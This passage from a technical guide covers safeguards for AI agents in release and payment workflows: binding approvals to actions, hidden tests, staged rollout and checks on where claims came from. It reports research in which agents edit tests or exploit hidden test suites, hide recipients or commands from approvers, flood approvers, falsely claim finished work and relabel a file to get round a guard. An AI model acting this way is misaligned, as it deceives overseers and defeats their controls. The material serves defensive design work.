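Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a person had a larger effect on those tasks. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 per cent. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. In the release graph, this option would be an edge from Edit to a person, for use when a test appears to be wrong.

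Access controls do not depend on the agent's cooperation. The researchers also tried making the tests read-only and restoring the original files before scoring. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop code written to recognise particular inputs. A company can likewise keep the test suite and the pipeline definition (the file that defines the release steps) where the agent cannot edit them. The gate then checks that the suite's hash matches the approved one.

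A new feature often makes an old test wrong, so a total ban on changing tests would block legitimate work. A more flexible option is GitHub's setting that requires approval from a designated "code owner" for any change to certain files. If people on another team own the tests and the pipeline definition, the agent can propose a change to them but cannot put it into effect. This protection depends on the owner reading the change carefully, and an owner could easily miss a deleted test among forty edited files. To make such deletions easier to notice, the company could require a separate pull request for changes to tests.

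Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, also catch code that passes the visible tests only by recognising them. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero, though agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. The experiment's design partly explains the near-zero rate, because an agent is unlikely to satisfy an absurd requirement it has never read. In the release example, the agent could use visible tests while editing, and the test service could run a hidden suite before deployment.

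The hidden test suite has to stay hidden while it runs. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes put exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. The test service should therefore run the agent's program where it cannot read the test files, and return little detail about failures. Repeated attempts still leak information, so a suite that the same agent has failed twenty times is no longer fully held out.

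A company can also have another model check the agent's work for signs of cheating. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, such monitors detected 86 to 89 per cent of cheating attempts on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks, which more closely resemble a real release. Monitoring is still worth having as an extra check.

### Staged rollout and rollback

Even a genuine pass on the version to be deployed covers only the cases that someone thought to test. Customers send unexpected data, and test environments rarely reproduce the load on a live service. In a staged rollout, the company therefore gives the new version to a small share of users first, compares its errors and speed with the old version's, and expands the rollout only if the results are acceptable.

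Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1 per cent of them to the new version. A fault that affects one request in 2,000 will cause about five failures on the first day, compared with about 500 in a full release. If requests fail independently, the chance of at least one failure that day is over 99 per cent. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing that day. A fault in the month-end accounts can appear only if this stage of the release includes the end of a month.

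In the workflow graph, Deploy becomes two protected actions with a check between them, as in Gu and Zhu's two-phase rollout. The second action must verify the digest again, or a rebuilt artifact could reach everyone based on the first artifact's results. On GitHub, a wait timer can delay the second stage but doesn't check anything. A custom protection rule can consult a monitoring service such as Datadog before the job continues, although GitHub still lists these rules as a preview.

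Rollback means returning to an earlier version when the new one causes problems. It is a deployment, so it should go through the gate. Binding makes this quick because the old artifact has its own signed test record, so the deploy step can accept it without a new test. A strict limit on the age of test results would hinder rollback during an outage, so the company may want an exception for the immediately preceding version.

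Rollback restores the old program but does not undo everything the new version did. If the new version converted the customer database to a new format, the old version may be unable to read it, so the company should first test the conversion on a copy of the data and keep a backup. Rollback also does not correct invoices that have already gone out with the wrong amounts.

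## Tying an approval to the payment that is made

The company has to decide which facts identify a transfer, because a payment has no file to hash. The payment service needs those facts to check that a manager approved the transfer it is about to send.

| What the approval fixes | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Payee and bank account | The money goes to the right company name at a stranger's account |
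| Amount | The agent misreads a decimal point and pays 9,000 instead of 900 |
| Currency | The agent pays 900 pounds instead of 900 euros |
| Purpose (the invoice number and a hash of the invoice) | The approval serves for another bill of the same amount |
| Approver | Someone with no authority to spend, or the agent itself, gives the approval |
| Expiry | The agent uses a March approval in June, after the goods have gone back |
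| Single use | A retry pays the supplier twice |

European payment law already covers part of this list. When a person pays online, the law ties the authentication code to the amount and the payee, requires that the payer see both, and makes the code invalid if either changes. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) extend the principle to any consequential action by an agent. They argue that an approval protects an action only if the approval is tied to exactly the action that runs and cannot be produced by an attacker who controls the agent.

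### Bank details that change after the approval

On Monday, a manager approves invoice 4471. The payment service stores the terms, computes a hash of them, and has it signed with the manager's key. On Tuesday, someone posing as the supplier emails that the company has changed banks, and the agent updates the supplier's record. On Wednesday, the agent requests the payment.

| Term | Approved on Monday | Requested on Wednesday |
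|---|---|---|
| Supplier | No. 208 | No. 208 |
| Account | Ending 3310 | Ending 7745 |
| Amount | 900.00 EUR | 900.00 EUR |
| Invoice | 4471, with its hash | 4471, with the same hash |

The service computes a hash from Wednesday's terms and refuses the payment because the hash differs from the signed one. A clerk who then compares the stored terms sees that only the account changed. If the supplier really has changed banks, the manager can approve the new terms, and the old approval lapses.

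A service that compared only the invoice number and the amount would have sent the money. A service that hashed the supplier number and looked up the account just before the transfer would also have sent it. This second mistake is similar to checking a file called `latest` and then fetching it again. The service has to look up the account before it asks for approval.

Binding would not have helped if the email had arrived on Sunday, because the manager would have approved the account ending 7745 and every later comparison would have matched. To catch this case, the match step can compare the account with the one that received the last payment, and a clerk can phone the supplier on a number that was on file before the email came.

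### Binding the approval to the whole call

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU), which runs on a separate machine from the agent and carries out protected actions itself. When the agent sends a tool call, the gateway rejects any argument that the tool does not define. It puts the rest into a standard form before hashing them, so that "900" and "900.00" give the same hash. It then stores the call and gives the agent only an identifier.

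The approver opens a page on a phone, reads a card describing the call, and confirms with a passkey, a signing key stored on the phone. The phone uses the passkey to sign a value combining the digest, the identifier and a random number. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent sends arguments that differ from the approved ones, the gateway refuses.

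The researchers analysed the design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. Their proof that a person approved every executed call requires three assumptions: the approver decides from the gateway's text, not the agent's explanation; only the phone's owner can register its first key; and the approval page shows the call that the phone is signing. Tamarin found an attack whenever they dropped one of these assumptions. The last is necessary because a passkey does not display what it signs.

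In scripted tests, the researchers compared ASU with approvals that covered a whole run or session. Attempts to change the arguments after approval, reuse an approval or extend a standing permission to a new recipient always succeeded against the broader approvals and never against ASU. The researchers expected this because an approval that does not name an action can be used for any action.

Kodathala and colleagues audited existing frameworks and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and four let someone change the action after the approval. LangGraph, one of the four, runs whatever arguments the saved run contains when it resumes, so anyone who can resume the run can replace the bank account and answer "approve". In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state allowed one approval to run the action twice. These are default behaviours,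 and a payment service that stores the approved terms itself does not depend on them.

### Who writes the approval screen

An approver who reads the agent's description of a payment knows only what the agent included. In one of the ASU tests, a user asked for a report to be sent to their boss. A compromised agent added a blind copy to an outside address and left it out of an otherwise truthful description. The researchers gave the request to 15 language models acting as automated approvers. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's description but refused it when they read the gateway's card, which listed both recipients in its title. An agent could hide a changed bank account in the same way, by writing "Pay invoice 4471, 900 euros" and leaving out the account.

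A trusted component therefore has to produce the screen from the call itself and treat the call's contents as possibly hostile. In another attack, the agent put 3,000 blank characters in front of a harmful command to push it off the screen. ASU's card replaces such a run with a short marker that gives its length. It also keeps names the agent chose apart from its own labels, so an argument called "Verified" does not look like the gateway's verdict. The agent's explanation appears in a closed box marked as untrusted.

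The researchers measured the effect on 609 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In each case, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action, and a simulated approver compared the screen with the task. Attacks succeeded in 54 per cent of cases with the agent's description and 3 per cent with the card. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, so the card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation. The success rate then fell from 54 to 5 per cent. A payment card is therefore safer without any text from the agent.

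In a further simulation, a card showing only the payee and amount let through 20 per cent of attacks, compared with 6 per cent for the full card, because it hid details such as an email's text or an extra recipient. The two terms in the European rule, payee and amount, may be enough for a card purchase, but they would not show that an agent had attached the payment to the wrong invoice.

In a larger set of 23 attacks, the 15 models caught 30 per cent from the agent's description and 98 per cent from the card. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests when using the card, compared with none when using the description. Placeholder text in the test material caused most of these refusals, and without them the rate would have been about 2 per cent.

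These tests used simulated approvers rather than people, with error rates that the researchers assumed. The phone added no measurable protection over a trusted screen on the agent's own computer, but no test compromised that screen. The argument for a separate phone is that malware on the agent's computer cannot reach it.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An accurate card for one action may show little of the combined effect of several. If payments above 1,000 euros need approval, an agent can settle a 4,000-euro bill without it by making five payments of 800 euros. ASU counters this by keeping a running total. By default, a user's agents need a fresh approval once they pass five actions or 200 dollars in ten minutes. In the tests, splitting a payment succeeded every time without such a total and never with it. A company would want a much longer window for invoices, since an agent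 can wait ten minutes between payments.

Totals do not help when the forbidden result concerns information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name looks ordinary. The request breaks the user's instruction only because the agent copied the raw rows into the file several steps earlier.

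The Cumulative Consent Ledger is a system that records where data came from. A trusted recorder logs the real inputs and effects of each tool call, not the agent's account of them. When the agent writes a file after reading three others, the record lists all three as sources, even if the agent copied nothing from them. This prevents a sensitive source from dropping out of the record. But a legitimate file of totals also has the raw rows as a source, so the monitor has to check how the agent derived a file as well as where its data came from. The monitor then compares the proposed action with the user's instruction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown.

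In a test on 120 scripted violations, the monitor caught 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alerts on 120 harmless cases. The researchers also used it as a gate that blocked both violations and unknown cases. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, malicious runs that took forbidden actions fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100. A second small model gave similar results.

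Without the record of origins, the monitor caught 60 per cent of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86 per cent. When the log was incomplete, the monitor caught 64 per cent, and blocking unknown cases reduced completed harmless work to 77 per cent. An agent with an unrestricted shell could leave similar gaps in the log by moving data through commands that the recorder cannot interpret.

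### Signed mandates in Google's payment protocol

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for agents that shop on a person's behalf. It represents approvals as mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes closed mandates, which authorise one final purchase, from open mandates, which set limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

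| Mandate | Closed form | Open form | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant's signed list of items and prices, with its hash | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | The merchant |
| Payment | The same hash, the payee, the amount with its currency, and the means of payment | Limits such as allowed payees, an amount range, a total budget and how often the agent may pay | The provider of the payment credential, the card network and the payment processor |

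The shared hash ties the payment to one list of items, so a stolen payment mandate cannot be used for another purchase. If the user is present, they approve both closed mandates on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that no language model may operate. If the user will be away, they instead use that screen to approve the open mandates, which name the agent's key, and the agent later signs the closed mandates itself. Ordinary code at the merchant and the payment companies checks the final purchase against the user's limits.

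In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user allows an agent to buy one pair of gold trainers from one merchant for up to 200 dollars, and the agent buys them for 199. The signatures show that the purchase was within the limits, but not whether the agent looked for a lower price, whether a planted review influenced it, or whether the limits expressed what the user wanted. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they rely on the limits to cap the cost of a bad choice. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand. They tested the protocol on their own installation because they found no complete public one.

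The mandates also would not detect Tuesday's change of bank details, because AP2 identifies a payee by an identifier, a name and an optional website, not by a bank account. That is enough for card purchases, where the merchant collects the money through its own processor, but a company that pays suppliers by bank transfer would have to add the account as an extra term.

When Kodathala and colleagues attacked AP2's reference software, its checks rejected every attempt to alter a bound term. They found two weaknesses around those checks. The sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chooses, but the mandate binds the payee's identifier, so two payees can look the same on the card. Also, a total budget works only if the company using the software keeps a running sum of earlier payments.

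The single-use rule has a similar weakness. AP2 forbids an agent to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but it allows payment companies to refuse overlapping purchases without requiring them to. Since the designers treat every agent as a potential attacker, a company should look for a payment provider that refuses them.

### Approvals that are given and approvals that are informed

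A valid signature shows that someone gave an approval, but the approval was informed only if that person understood what it would do. A dispute over a payment may depend on this difference. AP2's rules allow verified mandates to serve as evidence of what the user saw, which the signature alone does not prove. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a phone signed certain terms, but the claim that its owner saw them also assumes that the screen displayed them correctly.

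Hossain and colleagues tested how well people understand such requests. Each of the 80 volunteers used one of four screens to decide on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
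| Arguments, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The Consent Ledger screen quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact action and states its combined effect in one place, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It links that statement to the recorded events and leaves the decision to the approver. The ledger contains the same facts as the full log, so comparing the bottom two rows shows the effect of how the facts are arranged. After adjustment, the ledger reduced wrongful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It is much clearer that showing people the facts at all helps. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the ledger did no better than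 the log, with 7 wrongful approvals out of 30 on each.

The closest match to an altered bank account is a violation visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient. Participants approved 10 of 40 such requests with the log and 7 of 40 with the ledger. These are small numbers from unpaid volunteers, and an experienced accounts clerk may do better. But they suggest that some people will miss a changed account number on the screen in front of them, so the payment service should compare account numbers in code.

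Half of the requests in the study were forbidden, whereas fraudulent invoices are rare. If one invoice in 200 were fraudulent and approvers performed as they did with the ledger, they would refuse about 29 of the 200, about 28 of them genuine, and spend nearly two hours reading. They would then have good reason to start approving invoices by default. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, and cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell on how people accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar ones.

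An attacker can also deliberately tire the approver by sending requests until one is approved. ASU limits each session to one open request and six calls a minute, and locks out an agent after three refusals. In simulations, flooding succeeded in every trial without these limits and in 45 to 60 per cent of trials with them. The exact figures depend on assumed human error rates, but attacks can still succeed under any such limits because they reduce the number of attempts without making the approver more careful. Kodathala and colleagues found no limits in the seven frameworks where they could measure flooding.

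The match step already reduces managers' workload, since they never see the invoices that fail it. Large payments may need several signers, as explained in the discussion of false authority.

### When nobody answers

A manager who is on holiday neither approves nor refuses an invoice, so the approve step needs a third outcome with its own node, like the one for a failed test. The edge from that node can lead to a deputy who has authority to spend, or it can end the run and return the invoice to a clerk. It must not lead to Pay, because the workflow would then treat silence as consent, and a fraudster could get an invoice paid without approval by sending it while the manager is away.

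The expiry of an approval is separate from the deadline for answering. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the one for the gold trainers lasts an hour. In a closed mandate, the expiry field is optional. An hour is too short for an invoice that falls due in three weeks, but the company could return the goods or dispute the bill while a three-week approval is still valid. The manager could instead approve the invoice shortly before the due date.

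The payment service has to enforce the deadline for answering when the manager responds, and the approval's expiry when it sends the money. If the manager clicks "approve" after the deadline, the service should reject the answer and show the current terms. If the bank's system is down until after an approval expires, the service should ask for a new approval before it sends the money.

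## Branches decided by a model's unsupported claim

The path checks on the release graph establish that no run reaches Deploy without going through Passed. This still holds when the router relies on a model's answer about the tests instead of the test program's exit code. But if that answer is a false report that the tests passed, the run follows the same edges in the same order and deploys code that hasn't passed its tests.

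An unsupported claim is a statement, such as "tests pass", "identity verified" or "not a duplicate invoice", that comes without evidence the receiver can check. When a branch depends on such a claim, some runs will deploy broken code or pay a bill twice, even if every run follows the steps in order.

### A model as the condition on an edge

*MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) presents a system that builds a workflow from a general description of a task. A designer model writes the agents, the states and the conditions for moving between states, all in plain English. In each state, an agent does the work and a model called the "condition verifier" decides whether the agent's output meets one of the conditions. If it does, the run moves to the state that the condition names. Otherwise the verifier gives the agent feedback and the agent tries again, up to a maximum number of interactions.

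The researchers chose this design because earlier systems watched for particular strings in the output, which they consider too rigid for complex tasks. That criticism is fair when the task is to write a story or gather background information. But if a release workflow has the condition "if all tests pass, go to Deploy", and the agent writes "all tests pass apart from three unrelated failures", the verifier has to decide whether that meets the condition. The agent might also write "all tests pass" without running any. The verifier reads tool responses as well as the agent's text, but it can compare the claim with a test log only if the agent called the test tool. The verifier's prompt also begins with a copy of the agent's own prompt, so a misleading instruction there can mislead both.

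### Ten chances to pass

Suppose a judge, meaning a model that accepts or rejects another model's work, wrongly accepts 2 per cent of bad results. If an agent that cannot fix a bug submits ten bad versions, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge rejects all ten is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.82. The chance that it accepts at least one is therefore about 18 per cent. In general, this chance is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> for a false acceptance rate *f* and *n* bad submissions.

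| False acceptance rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5.9% | 18.3% | 63.6% |
| 33.6% | 33.6% | 70.7% | 98.3% | Over 99.9% |

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers, reports the higher rate for one LLM verifier on a set of maths problems. Another model, tested on different material, wrongly accepted only 2 per cent of answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of the correct ones. A strict judge therefore has its own drawback, since each wrong rejection causes another attempt.

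The calculation assumes that the agent never succeeds. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give a formula for the more usual case. If each attempt is correct with probability *α*, and the judge accepts every correct result and a share *ε* of the wrong ones, the probability that an accepted result is wrong is

(1 − *α*)*ε* / (*α* + (1 − *α*)*ε*).

With *ε* at 2 per cent, about 2 per cent of accepted results are wrong if the agent is right half the time. The share rises to 28 per cent if the agent is right once in twenty attempts, and to 66 per cent if it is right once in a hundred. A judge that is a reasonable gate for easy bugs is therefore a poor one for bugs the agent can barely fix.

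This makes a late acceptance more suspicious than an early one, because it usually means that the task is hard. Rao and colleagues tested this by having human experts reassess maths answers that a verifier had accepted. The experts found 28 per cent of the accepted answers wrong when the first acceptance came within two attempts, 35 per cent when it took three or four, and 49 per cent when it took five to eight. Two LLM judges reviewing the same kind of sample found less than half as many errors in most groups, so a second model would have missed many of the errors.

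For a single task with fixed rates, a retry limit does not change the share of accepted results that are wrong, because the number of attempts does not appear in the formula. But lowering the limit from ten attempts to three reduces the chance that a hopeless task gets through from 18 per cent to 6 per cent. A limit also stops the hardest tasks before the later attempts, when accepted results are most often wrong. However, some tasks the agent would have solved on the seventh attempt go to a person instead.

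### Why real retries are not independent

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) sends each question to its judge in a fresh context window, with no memory of earlier questions, and treats the verdicts as independent. A fresh window removes one source of dependence, but the model and its prompt stay the same, so a judge that overlooks skipped tests in a long log will probably overlook them every time.

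The true figure can be lower than 18 per cent if the checks are not independent. For example, if an agent submits the same bad version ten times and the judge's verdict depends only on the content, all ten checks give the same verdict, so resubmitting a rejected version never gets it passed.

Feedback can also move the figure in the other direction. After a rejection, an agent may correct the fault or only change the wording the judge objected to. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols or generic opening lines raised average false acceptance rates to 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o. These are older models, and newer judges may be harder to fool. But an agent that repeatedly revises its message is searching for something the judge will accept, whether or not it intends to deceive.

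A judge's error rate also varies with the task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that a model checking software patches was more lenient on easy issues. Estimating a separate rate for each issue cut the error in forecasts of success from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points. A company that measures an average rate on last year's bugs therefore cannot assume it will hold for a particular difficult bug.

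Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Unanimous agreement is still some evidence, but a developer can't calculate the chance that every judge is wrong by multiplying their error rates.

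### What code can look up and what it cannot

A reliable check helps more in a long workflow than in a short one. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses chains of steps in which later steps don't reveal an earlier mistake. To keep the same overall reliability without feedback on correctness, an agent has to repeat each step a number of times that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the chain's length. With a perfect check after each step, the number of repetitions per step no longer has to grow with the chain. Whether such a check is possible depends on the kind of condition being checked.

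| Kind of condition | Release example | Invoice example | Who or what should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code can look it up | The test program finished without an error | The ledger already contains this supplier's invoice number | Code |
| Evidence supports it but cannot settle it | The change fixes the fault that a customer reported | Two invoices with different numbers bill the same delivery | Code collects the evidence, and a person decides where the stakes are high |
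| It is a matter of interpretation | The new error message is clear enough | The supplier's description matches what the company ordered | A person, or a model where mistakes are cheap |

One claim often contains all three. To check that an invoice is "not a duplicate", code can search the ledger for the same supplier and invoice number. A matching amount and delivery date under a different number are evidence of a duplicate, but the supplier may have delivered the same goods twice. Deciding whether "site support, March" and "maintenance visit" describe the same work requires interpretation. Code can also check that a caller typed the passcode sent to a customer's phone, which is good evidence of identity, although someone else may have the phone.

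Splitting the claim this way lets a developer give the model a narrower job. The model compares the descriptions and may send an invoice to a clerk, but its verdict alone never sends one to Pay. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the clerk's time, and the coded checks and the manager's approval are still in place if the model misses a duplicate.

The router also needs a record of which kind of check produced a result. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. The "presumably" verdicts rest on a heuristic component, not a deterministic one. A release workflow could require "satisfied" before Deploy and accept "presumably satisfied" before an internal demonstration.

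### A false "true" is still well formed

Developers often replace a free-text message with a typed field, such as `tests_passed`, which accepts only true or false. The router then no longer has to interpret "mostly passing", and code can stop the run if the value is missing or misspelled. A sentence planted in a log can't reach the router directly, because the field can't hold text. But if a model fills in the field, the planted sentence can still influence the value, and format checks will accept `true` even when the tests didn't pass.

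A field can also hide uncertainty that a sentence would have expressed. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent may have several plausible answers while the interface accepts only one. The next agent receives that answer without the uncertainty and treats it as settled. *LProp* (2026) makes the same point about handoffs and adds that later steps may then miss the chance to verify the assumption. A third value, "unknown", lets a model record uncertainty, but it does not help when the model is confident and wrong.

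Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured how different formats affect an error already in a message. Each message contained twelve facts about a task, and a chain of six model calls rewrote it, each working only from the previous version. After the third call, Zeng changed the name of one person responsible for a task to a wrong one. The wrong name survived to the end in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format, and in 97 per cent of those using JSON, a common format for typed fields. The error did not noticeably damage the other facts.

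Nothing else in the message revealed the right name, so no format could have restored it. Similarly, the router can't check a field such as `tests_passed` if it is sent alone. If the message also includes a reference to the test run, the router can look up the result at the test service and no longer needs the model's "true".

### How claims change as agents pass them on

A claim can lose its qualifications as it passes between agents. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous text and an instruction to share its important parts with the next agent. A news article about a library renovation began with 26 marked items of information, and on average 8.8 survived. The place name always survived, while hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step. The claims they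 qualified often lasted longer, so a tentative statement could become an unqualified one.

The chains also made some texts less certain. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten scored about 4.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. Tentative versions gained up to 1.78 points and assertive ones lost up to 2.60. A router at the end of such a chain would receive a guess and a proven result worded with nearly the same confidence.

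How much information a chain of models loses depends heavily on the instruction. Zeng told each model to pass on the complete message, and a strong model preserved at least 97.3 per cent of the facts after six steps in every format. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved 61 to 82 per cent. Long chains of capable models can therefore preserve nearly all the facts, but asking for "the important parts" makes them more likely to drop caveats, and many workflows summarise between steps to save space.

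A step in a workflow can also pass on a caveat but make it sound optional. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with an unmet requirement, such as a security review that had to happen before a file could leave the company. A reviewing model correctly identified the requirement, and a second step rewrote the findings as a handoff for another model, which chose an action. In one example, the handoff described the missing review as a formality to complete later, and the file went out. When the researchers compressed the findings over several steps, 97.2 per cent of handoffs no longer presented the requirement as binding.

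Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 weakened handoffs and gave each to two models. Before the repair, the models took a forbidden action in 85.2 per cent of cases. This fell to zero when the handoffs again included an explicit stop, the missing requirement, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. In a separate comparison, adding only the stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 per cent to zero, but adding only the missing requirement left them at 73.4 per cent. The models were following a policy that treated the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, which probably raised the failure rates. Even so, a model can clearly be told that a test is missing without treating that as a reason not to deploy. A deploy step that looks up the test result itself avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on a summary.

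### Receipts as evidence that a step ran

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested software that marks a step as done only when it receives a receipt, which combines a code for the step with the number of the current request. A sentence such as "step 3 is complete" does not mark the step as done.

In the main experiment, a simulated user gave an agent a procurement project and then asked for its steps out of order over 44 turns. The user cancelled one step midway and sometimes mentioned a finished step without asking the agent to repeat it. The agent had to carry out each requested step once, and only when its prerequisites were complete. The researchers compared four ways of connecting the record of completed steps to the agent.

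| Condition | What the agent receives | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The plan and the conversation so far | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | An accurate list of each step's status | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directive | An instruction for this turn, such as "already done, do not redo" | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement | The same instruction, while software refuses steps that break the rules | 98% | 95% | 98% |

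The figures give the share of 128 ten-step projects that the agent completed without error. An accurate checklist only weakly controlled the agent's actions. In one run, the agent wrote that the checklist already marked a step as done, then repeated the step. With reasoning turned on, the larger model did much better without any enforcement, and the difference between directives and enforcement was no longer statistically significant.

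The main experiment provides little evidence about false claims of completion, because its steps involved no real work and the agent produced a receipt by writing one line of text. A second version used real tools, which recorded each request number in a file. Over 50 projects, Qwen3-235B's success rose in the same order, from 34 to 62, 96 and 98 per cent. A receipt from a tool is better evidence, since the agent has to run the tool to get one. But the tools in this experiment never failed, whereas a test suite can run and fail. A release workflow therefore needs a receipt that records the outcome, like the signed test records described earlier.

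Enforcement also relied on a model for one judgement. Before each turn, a call to the agent's own model matched the user's request to a step in the plan. When another model reworded the requests, the accuracy of this matching fell only from 100 to 97.6 per cent, but success under enforcement fell from 100 to 78 per cent. A single wrong match could cause the software to report an unfinished step as done, and the agent would act on that report. Performance in the transcript condition did not fall, because the agent interpreted the reworded requests correctly by itself.

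Another problem was that Qwen3.6-35B replied as though it had done the work in 70 of the 86 steps that the software refused. Telling the agent about the refusal in the same turn eliminated these replies. On ten-step projects in an earlier version of the test, enforcement used 8 per cent fewer tokens than the plain transcript because the agent's replies were shorter, and the extra matching calls at most cancelled out this reduction. The checklist used 34 per cent more tokens than the plain transcript.

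On two outside benchmarks, the results differed by the kind of condition. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the rules depend mostly on recorded facts, enforcement raised Qwen3-235B's success from 39 to 54 per cent. On PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise from free text when an earlier intention has become due, enforcing the matching model's judgement reduced Qwen3.6-35B's score from 63 to 55 per cent. The software refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct, because it enforced the matching model's judgement even when that judgement was wrong.

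### Guards that check where a fact came from

A receipt protects a gate only if the gate reads the original, not a copy the agent can change. Abdullah X (2026) tested this difference in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*. A planning agent held one organisation's restricted file and needed a specialist to work on it. Using an outside specialist earned the agent a higher score than using an internal one, but the file could go outside only after approval or authorised removal of its sensitive content.

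One guard checked the file's current permission label. In some scenarios, an ordinary change such as relabelling the file could switch that label to "allowed", although the original restriction still applied. The other checked the original restriction and whether a recognised event had lifted it. Each guard was tested in 384 runs across four models.

| Result | Guard reading the current label | Guard reading the origin |
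|---|---|---|
| Runs with a forbidden transfer | 22 | 0 |
| Runs with at least one blocked attempt | 32 | 51 |
| Blocked runs that later finished within the rules | 22 | 44 |
| Blocked runs that later broke the rules | 8 | 0 |

All 22 forbidden transfers occurred among the 96 runs where relabelling could change the permission. DeepSeek V3.2 made 18 of them. In one, it recognised that the current policy blocked the outside specialist, relabelled the file and then sent it. Nobody had told it to look for a way around the guard, though the prompt revealed that the guard checked the current label. After a refusal, the agent kept control and usually found a permitted route. These 44 recoveries matter because a guard could also prevent every violation by ending each risky run.

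The experiment deliberately built the weakness into the first guard, so the 22 failures do not estimate how often deployed systems fail. Agents given a detailed prompt and no guard also made no forbidden transfers, and never attempted one. That is a strong result for prompting, but it depends on how the models behave, and zero failures in 384 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 1 per cent.

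In the release example, a `tests_passed` field that any node can overwrite has the same weakness as the file's label, so the gate should read the test service's own record instead. But checking where a record came from does not show that it is true. If the record began as a model's opinion of a test log, the gate will correctly trace it to that opinion, but the model's error rate as a judge still applies.

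## False assertions of authority between agents

Suppose the company's invoice workflow has one agent that reads suppliers' emails and another that requests payments. The mail agent tells the payment agent, "The finance director has approved this." The graph has an edge between the two agents, so the message took a permitted route. But the mail agent may have copied the sentence from a fraudster's email, or shortened "I have asked the finance director to approve this".

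A false assertion of authority is a message claiming that an authorised person or agent has approved something when none has. Unlike a test result, an approval is valid only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week study of agents with email accounts and command lines, found that agents obeyed people other than their owners and that false identities could deceive them.

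### Who can send, who can approve and who can act

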